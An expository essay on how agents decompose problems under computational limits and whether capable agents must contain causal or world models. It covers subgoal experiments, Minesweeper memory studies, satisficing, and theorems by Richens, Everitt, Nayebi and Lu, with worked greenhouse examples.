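Correa, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, tested whether people choose subgoals that reduce the computation needed for planning. Their model scores a subgoal by the length of the resulting route plus the time a search algorithm takes to find it, averaged over the journeys a person might make. Suppose a direct route from work to the post office has 6 steps and takes 40 steps of search to find, while a route through a familiar café has 7 steps and takes 20 to find. The totals are 46 and 27, so the café is a good subgoal for this journey even though it makes the route longer.

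The best subgoal depends on the search algorithm. In one simulation, using the midpoint of a route as a subgoal reduced the work of two systematic searches but increased that of a random walk. The random walk often reached the goal without passing through the midpoint, so having to visit it first only caused delay.

In the experiment, each participant learned one of 30 eight-location networks, chosen at random from those that suited the test. Participants made 60 journeys, during which they saw only the connections from their current location. After every four journeys, they saw a map of all the connections. The locations were arranged in a circle in random order, so distances on the screen gave no clue to the route. The researchers then asked participants which location they would visit on the way between two others, which they would set as a subgoal, and where they would teleport. Of the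 952 people who finished, 806 had navigated well enough to be included.

The researchers compared their model with two other accounts of why people divide tasks. In one, people look for the division that gives the shortest description of the best routes. In the other, they infer which locations form natural regions. The best predictor of the answers was the version of the researchers' model that searches all one-step routes, then all routes of up to two steps, and so on.

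A simpler measure, betweenness centrality, predicted the answers better still. It counts how often a location lies on the shortest routes between other locations. Correa and colleagues suggest that people may use something like it as a shortcut for finding subgoals that reduce search. They doubt that participants calculated it exactly, because that requires finding the shortest routes between all pairs of locations. Betweenness also predicted the answers better than the number of visits did, so participants weren't simply naming the places they had visited most.

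The evidence that people planned with these subgoals is weaker. When participants took one of several equally short routes, it passed through the subgoal they later named 75.3% of the time, compared with the 70.5% expected if they had chosen among those routes at random. The gap between the journey and the question may have weakened this relationship. The instructions also explained what a subgoal was and suggested setting some, so the experiment can't show how often people use subgoals unprompted.

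### Reasoning within working memory

Dividing a problem can reduce the load on working memory as well as search time. Cheyette, Chen and colleagues, in *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (2025), use Minesweeper to study the limits of working memory. In this game, the player works out which hidden squares contain mines from numbers on a grid that show how many mines are in the neighbouring squares.

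Their model considers a few squares at a time and keeps a list of the possible arrangements of mines there. Each new clue rules out some arrangements but may bring in more squares. If the list exceeds the memory limit, the model forgets some arrangements at random, which can lead it to a false conclusion. Before using another clue, it estimates how much it would learn, how much it would forget and how long this would take. It may then clear its memory and start on a different part of the board. This is close to Russell and Wefald's rule, but also counts forgetting as a drawback.

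In the first experiment, the researchers recruited 114 people and excluded 11. Participants had to solve squares in a fixed order, which the researchers designed to need little memory on some boards and more on others. Only some participants could see the answers to earlier squares. Orders that needed more memory made participants less accurate at the start. Those who couldn't see earlier answers began about as well as the others but became less accurate as the game went on. Having answers on the board seems to have reduced how much participants needed to remember.

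In the second experiment, 55 people chose their own order, but could see the numbers only through a small window that they moved with the mouse. They marked 92% of squares correctly on average. The model fitted their behaviour best with a memory limit of 13.8 bits. By the model's measure, any list of possible arrangements for four squares needs at most 13.7 bits, but a list of four arrangements for five squares needs 15.1. The model would therefore have to divide almost any board into very small parts.

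Removing the memory limit made the model's predictions much worse. Keeping the limit but removing the penalty for expected forgetting also made them worse, by about a third as much. This supports the idea that people account for their own memory limits when they choose what to think about next. But the model predicted some details only moderately well. The correlation between how long people looked at a square and how long the model spent on it was 0.54. Cheyette and colleagues also assume that people know exactly how much they have forgotten, though they acknowledge that real estimates are probably noisy and biased.

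## Whether utility maximisation still describes agents that decompose

Someone who clears a Minesweeper board a few squares at a time, or walks to the post office by way of a familiar café, isn't calculating the expected utility of every possible plan. Theorists disagree about whether utility maximisation still helps to describe such agents. Some keep it as the standard for judging methods that fall short of it, while others replace it with an account of simple rules that work well enough. Still others expect capable agents to search for plans in a structured model of the world, and so to resemble an ideal utility maximiser in both method and results.

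### Keeping the rule as a standard

Regret compares what an agent obtains with what the best policy would have obtained, regardless of how the agent chose. A greenhouse owner who runs the fan on hot days out of habit averages −40 a day, the best possible result, without calculating anything. Theorists who work on AIXI likewise use the ideal as a benchmark and ask how close a computable agent comes to it.

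Applying the standard requires an estimate of the best achievable value, or a bound on it, such as one from a relaxation. Without either, the agent's regret is still well defined, but we may not be able to tell how large it is.

### Good enough

Herbert Simon argued that real agents satisfice, meaning they take the first option they find that is good enough. He introduced the word in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956).

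Suppose the greenhouse owner is selling a crop. Each buyer's offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and asking a buyer costs 1. An owner who picks a rough threshold of 70 and accepts the first offer above it asks 3.3 buyers and sells for 85 on average, which leaves 81.7 after the cost of asking. The best rule also uses a fixed threshold, t, at which the expected improvement from asking one more buyer, (100 − t)²/200, equals the cost of 1. This gives t ≈ 85.9, and the owner then expects to keep 85.9, only about 4 more than with the rough threshold.

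Simon's agent can satisfice without knowing how offers are distributed. It raises its threshold for accepting an offer when good offers come easily and lowers it when they don't. A defender of the ideal rule could say that satisficing works here because it is the optimal rule with a slightly wrong threshold, but the owner can work out the right threshold only by knowing the distribution of offers.

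A similar, more recent view concerns agents shaped by training or natural selection. Its supporters argue that comparing all possible actions takes so much computation that such agents mostly use learned heuristics, habits of thought that were associated with past success, and only sometimes plan explicitly. They add that selection needn't give an agent the selection criterion as its goal. For example, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but early humans had no concept of genes to want to pass on. Supporters doubt that more training or computing power would turn such an agent into something like AIXI, though they don't claim to know what it would become instead.

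A learned heuristic can have very low regret in familiar conditions, but its difference from planning appears when conditions change. A plant owner who has learned to water whenever leaves droop will do well until the leaves droop from too much water.

### Search in a structured model

John Wentworth, who wrote the post on general-purpose search, expects trained systems to develop a search process that works on many problems. Thane Ruthenis gives a related account in *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors*, where an agent works backwards from what it observes, such as a news article, to the events behind it. The agent also works backwards from a result it wants to what would cause that result, and from there to its own actions. Between these two steps, it simulates the world forwards to allow for what will happen while it is thinking. Ruthenis grants that real agents take shortcuts,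 such as gathering resources before they know what they will use them for, but argues that knowledge of the intermediate causes still shapes these shortcuts.

He supports the comparison between inference and planning with a piece of mathematics. Any utility function U can be turned into a target probability distribution u, in which outcome x has a probability proportional to e^U(x). Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the cross-entropy

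H(p, u) = −Σ p(x) ln u(x)

where p is the distribution of outcomes that the agent brings about. A commenter points out that this doesn't make p resemble u. If u gives a good outcome probability 0.9 and a bad one 0.1, matching it gives a cross-entropy of about 0.33, while making the good outcome certain gives about 0.11. The maximiser therefore puts everything on the best outcome, whereas someone drawing inferences should keep some probability on the alternative. The two processes do match if the agent pays Ortega and colleagues' charge for departing from a uniform default, with α = 1, because the best policy is then exactly u.

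Ruthenis says he is unsure whether the picture is a real insight or a mistake, and that it lacks a theory of approximation. In the comments he adds that the world's forward steps may be easy to compute while working backwards through them is NP-complete. This fits the results on inference, where an observation can make an easy estimate NP-hard. He hopes research on abstraction will show how an agent can leave out most of the world and still plan well.

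### Whether approximation removes the difficulty

Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012) argue in *Intractability and the Use of Heuristics in Psychological Explanations* that psychologists don't make a theory tractable by saying, as they often do, that people use heuristics to approximate its ideal calculation. If a heuristic came close to the ideal answer in every case, it would be a fast approximation method, and many hard problems have no such method unless P equals NP. If it comes close only in some cases, psychologists have to specify which ones.

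If P and NP differ, the hardness results for inference and for limited-memory problems rule out fast algorithms with guaranteed approximations, as well as fast exact ones. "Close" to the best action can also mean either similar in form or similar in utility. On a panel where only one setting starts the machine, a setting with one switch wrong is close in form but has no utility.

One reply is that some hard problems are easy to approximate, as when an agent meets most of a formula's conditions by flipping coins to set its variables. Another is that agents rarely face the worst cases. A commenter on Ruthenis's post suggests that animals survive partly by avoiding situations that would require them to do the impossible.

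This second reply largely agrees with van Rooij and colleagues, who recommend restricting a theory to the inputs on which its calculation is tractable. Assuming low treewidth or informative observations does this. Their argument refutes the claim that heuristics approximate the ideal rule in general, but a researcher can still use the rule to measure regret, because that doesn't require assuming that the agent computes anything like it.

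### Getting closer to the ideal and doing worse

Another argument comes from economics. Lipsey and Lancaster (1956), in *The General Theory of Second Best*, showed that when an economy can't meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the others may no longer be desirable. Likewise, an agent that can't be ideal in every respect may do worse by becoming ideal in one more respect.

For example, the greenhouse fan costs 20 a day to run and saves 25, a quarter of the crop's value. Suppose the owner wrongly believes that the crop is worth 70 and the electricity costs 15. The fan then seems to save 17.5 at a cost of 15, so the owner runs it, which is the right decision. If the owner learns the true price of electricity but not the true value of the crop, the fan seems to save 17.5 at a cost of 20. The owner switches it off and is 5 a day worse off than before learning the price.

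Decomposition can produce the same effect. Dietterich's robot took longer to reach its goal because its subtask was to leave the first room as quickly as possible.

These examples are evidence against copying the ideal agent feature by feature, but not against measuring agents by regret, since the owner's regret correctly rises by 5 when they learn the price. Bounded optimality avoids the problem by scoring the whole program instead of its separate features.

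Some ways of approaching an ideal are also sure to reduce error. Suppose the owner is 60% confident that tomorrow will be hot and 60% confident that it won't. Whatever the weather, the squared errors of these two beliefs add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Lowering both to 50% reduces the total to 0.50 either way. Raising one to 100% and lowering the other to 0% would also make the beliefs consistent, but the total would be 2 if the owner picked the wrong one. The smallest correction that restores consistency always reduces this error, but other corrections may not.

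### Reading a causal model from choices

Researchers have also tried to prove what capable agents are like. They assume an agent performs at a certain level and derive something about what it must have learned.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision and keeps its regret low under every intervention on the environment that changes a variable's value by a fixed rule, and under every random mixture of these interventions. The agent knows which intervention has taken place. Its decision must not affect the variables through which the environment determines its utility, and the best policy must depend on how the environment behaves.

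"Robust agents learn causal world models" proves that the choices of an agent with zero regret determine the causal graph and all the probabilities for the variables that influence its utility, directly or indirectly. This holds for all environments except finely tuned ones, which have probability zero under any smooth distribution. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to it, and the recovered graph may lack some weak connections.

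The proof relies on finding the mixture of interventions at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose the owner can buy insurance that costs 30 and pays 100 if the crop wilts. A tester wants to find r, the owner's implied probability that the crop wilts if the fan is forced off. The tester announces that the fan will be forced off with probability q, and that the crop will otherwise be kept healthy. The insurance then has an expected net value of 100qr − 30, so the owner buys it only if q is above 0.3/r. If the owner starts buying at q = 0.6, then r = 0.5.

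With the fan forced on, the owner never buys, so the tester uses a different mixture, whose alternative is to make the crop wilt. The owner stops buying when q passes 14/15, which implies a wilting probability of 0.25. The two probabilities differ, so the fan affects wilting. The full proof repeats this kind of calculation for every variable, working back through the graph from the utility.

The theorem assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment, so it covers insurance but not switching the fan, which changes whether the crop wilts. It also excludes MDPs in which actions change the state. Richens and Everitt expect that they could extend the theorem, since they make this assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

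*An Illustrated Summary of "Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model"* objects that real agents aren't told about interventions and have to notice them with their senses. One of the paper's authors replies in the comments that adapting without being told is strictly harder, so an agent that can do it must also have learned a causal model. The post's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the tester chooses the variables, so the same person would yield one model in terms of salt and blood pressure and another in terms of diet and life expectancy. The procedure shows what the agent's choices imply about those variables, but not whether the agent consults a model in its head.

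### Reading a world model from goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study agents whose actions change the state. They assume that the environment is finite, the agent observes it fully, its transition probabilities are fixed, and every state can be reached from every other. The agent is given either a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

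The agent's policy then determines each transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the error bound is about 0.019. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as an optimal agent on goals with a thousand subgoals reveals the probability to within 0.057.

In the proof, the agent bets on its own future. In the earlier crop example, picking from a strong crop leaves it strong with probability 0.2. Suppose the owner will pick from a strong crop ten times, feeding it back to strength in between, and must first commit to one of two goals, either that the crop stays strong at most r times or that it stays strong more than r times. For r = 1 the best choice is "more than", which succeeds with probability 0.62, and for r = 2 it is "at most", which succeeds with probability 0.68. If the owner switches between these two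 values of r, we can infer that the probability of the crop staying strong after a pick is between about 0.16 and 0.26. With a hundred picks, the range shrinks to about 0.196 to 0.206.

Agents that care only about the next step need no model of the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that a policy that is optimal for all one-step goals may contain no information about these probabilities, because the same choices can be optimal whatever the probabilities are. An owner who only wants a strong crop tomorrow can always feed it without knowing how likely feeding is to work.

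In the experiments, the agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's main assumption. The recovered models were still fairly accurate as long as the agents performed well on average.

### Average performance and hidden states

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) assumes low average regret over a specified set of goals instead of a guarantee for every goal, and lets the agent choose at random. The proof again uses bets. If one side of a bet wins with probability 0.7 and the other with 0.3, an agent that picks the worse side a fraction w of the time has a relative regret of w × 0.4/0.7. An average regret of 0.02 on such bets limits w to 3.5%. On a bet with odds of 0.51 to 0.49, the same regret allows w to be about 51%, so the agent's choices on close bets provide almost no information. Averaging over many bets still gives an approximate transition model,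 which improves as the regret falls and the number of attempts rises.

If choosing an action amounts to an intervention, this model gives the probabilities of next states under do(a). It doesn't generally determine what would have happened to a particular crop if the owner had acted differently.

Nayebi's results extend to POMDPs, where the transition probabilities generally can't be recovered because states are hidden. For this setting, the results show that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that lead to clearly different predictions. Suppose a bet wins with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, and the two histories are equally common. An agent that can't remember which one occurred has to bet the same way after both, so it picks the worse side half the time. Its average relative regret is ½ × 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.44, whichever way it bets.

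### Nobody is reliable at everything

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *World Models in Pieces* that requiring the guarantee for every goal is too strict. They consider any agent that uses a fixed rule to pick actions from the current state and the goal, and that falls short of optimal on some goal. For every δ below 1, they prove that there is a long enough goal on which the agent's chance of success is less than 1 − δ times the best possible.

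The proof repeats the goal on which the agent falls short. Suppose the agent succeeds at it 95% as often as the best policy. If a longer goal requires 14 successes in a row, with a return to the start after each, the agent succeeds less than half as often as the best policy, since 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.49. With 45 repetitions, it succeeds less than a tenth as often. This assumes that the agent attempts each repetition as it would attempt the goal alone.

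The lay summary of *World Models in Pieces* describes uniform reliability on all possible goals as impossible in complex environments. The theorem itself exempts optimal agents and needs goals of unlimited length, but it doesn't require the environment to be complex. It doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes the maximum length of the goals in advance.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If an agent does well on a small family of goals that depend only on that transition, the tester can accurately infer the transition's probability from the agent's choices. For P = 0.2, a hundred attempts and δ = 0.01, the error is at most about 0.007. However, to certify a transition, the tester has to know its true probability or have a good estimate of it. Otherwise the tester may mistake poor choices for good ones, because the same choices could be good in a world with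 different probabilities.

In another test, set in a maze with 625 cells, agents that had to fetch a key and open a door took nearly the best route when the key and door were at certified transitions. When the task used a pen and paper at uncertified transitions, the agents often got stuck in loops.

### Whether a capable agent has to decompose

All these theorems concern the agent's policy, not how the agent produces it. An enormous table of responses and a planner that works through subgoals could have the same policy, and a tester would recover the same model from both. Richens and colleagues say that their result doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan. The subgoals in their proof don't show that the agent decomposes problems either, because the tester supplies them.

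The theorems support half of what Wentworth and Ruthenis expect. Agents that succeed at long and varied goals must have learned how their world works, but they needn't search. The theorems are also compatible with the learned-heuristics view, provided that the heuristics together contain the same information. Lu and colleagues' result fits that view, since it allows an agent to be accurate about the transitions it relies on and badly wrong about others.

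Nayebi comes closest to a theorem about decomposition, proving that tasks arranged in separate blocks select for "informational modularity". This modularity describes how information is organised inside the agent, and the blocks come from the tasks used to evaluate it. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

None of the proofs limits the agent's computation, although limited computation is the main reason agents decompose. Adding a limit would rule out the lookup table. With 20 states there are about 10¹³ sequences of ten goal states, so an agent of modest size can't store a response to each and has to compute some of the responses. The hardness results imply that it can do this quickly on large problems only by exploiting some structure in them.

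But an agent can also exploit structure that doesn't divide a problem into parts. Suppose a panel has a hundred switches, and each condition requires an odd number of switches to be on among about fifty chosen at random. Nearly every switch shares a condition with every other, so there are no narrow connections at which to divide the panel. An agent can still solve it in about a million steps, because the conditions follow simple arithmetic and can be treated as simultaneous equations.

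To find out whether an agent decomposes, researchers have to look at how it works inside. Richens and Everitt describe a 2022 experiment by Li and colleagues on a language model trained to predict legal moves in Othello. Li and colleagues found a representation of the board inside the model. When they altered it, the model's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike those in its training. This is evidence, which the predictions alone couldn't provide, that the model uses the representation. A similar test for decomposition would change the value an agent assigns to reaching a subgoal and check whether its plans for getting there change while its plans for afterwards stay the same.
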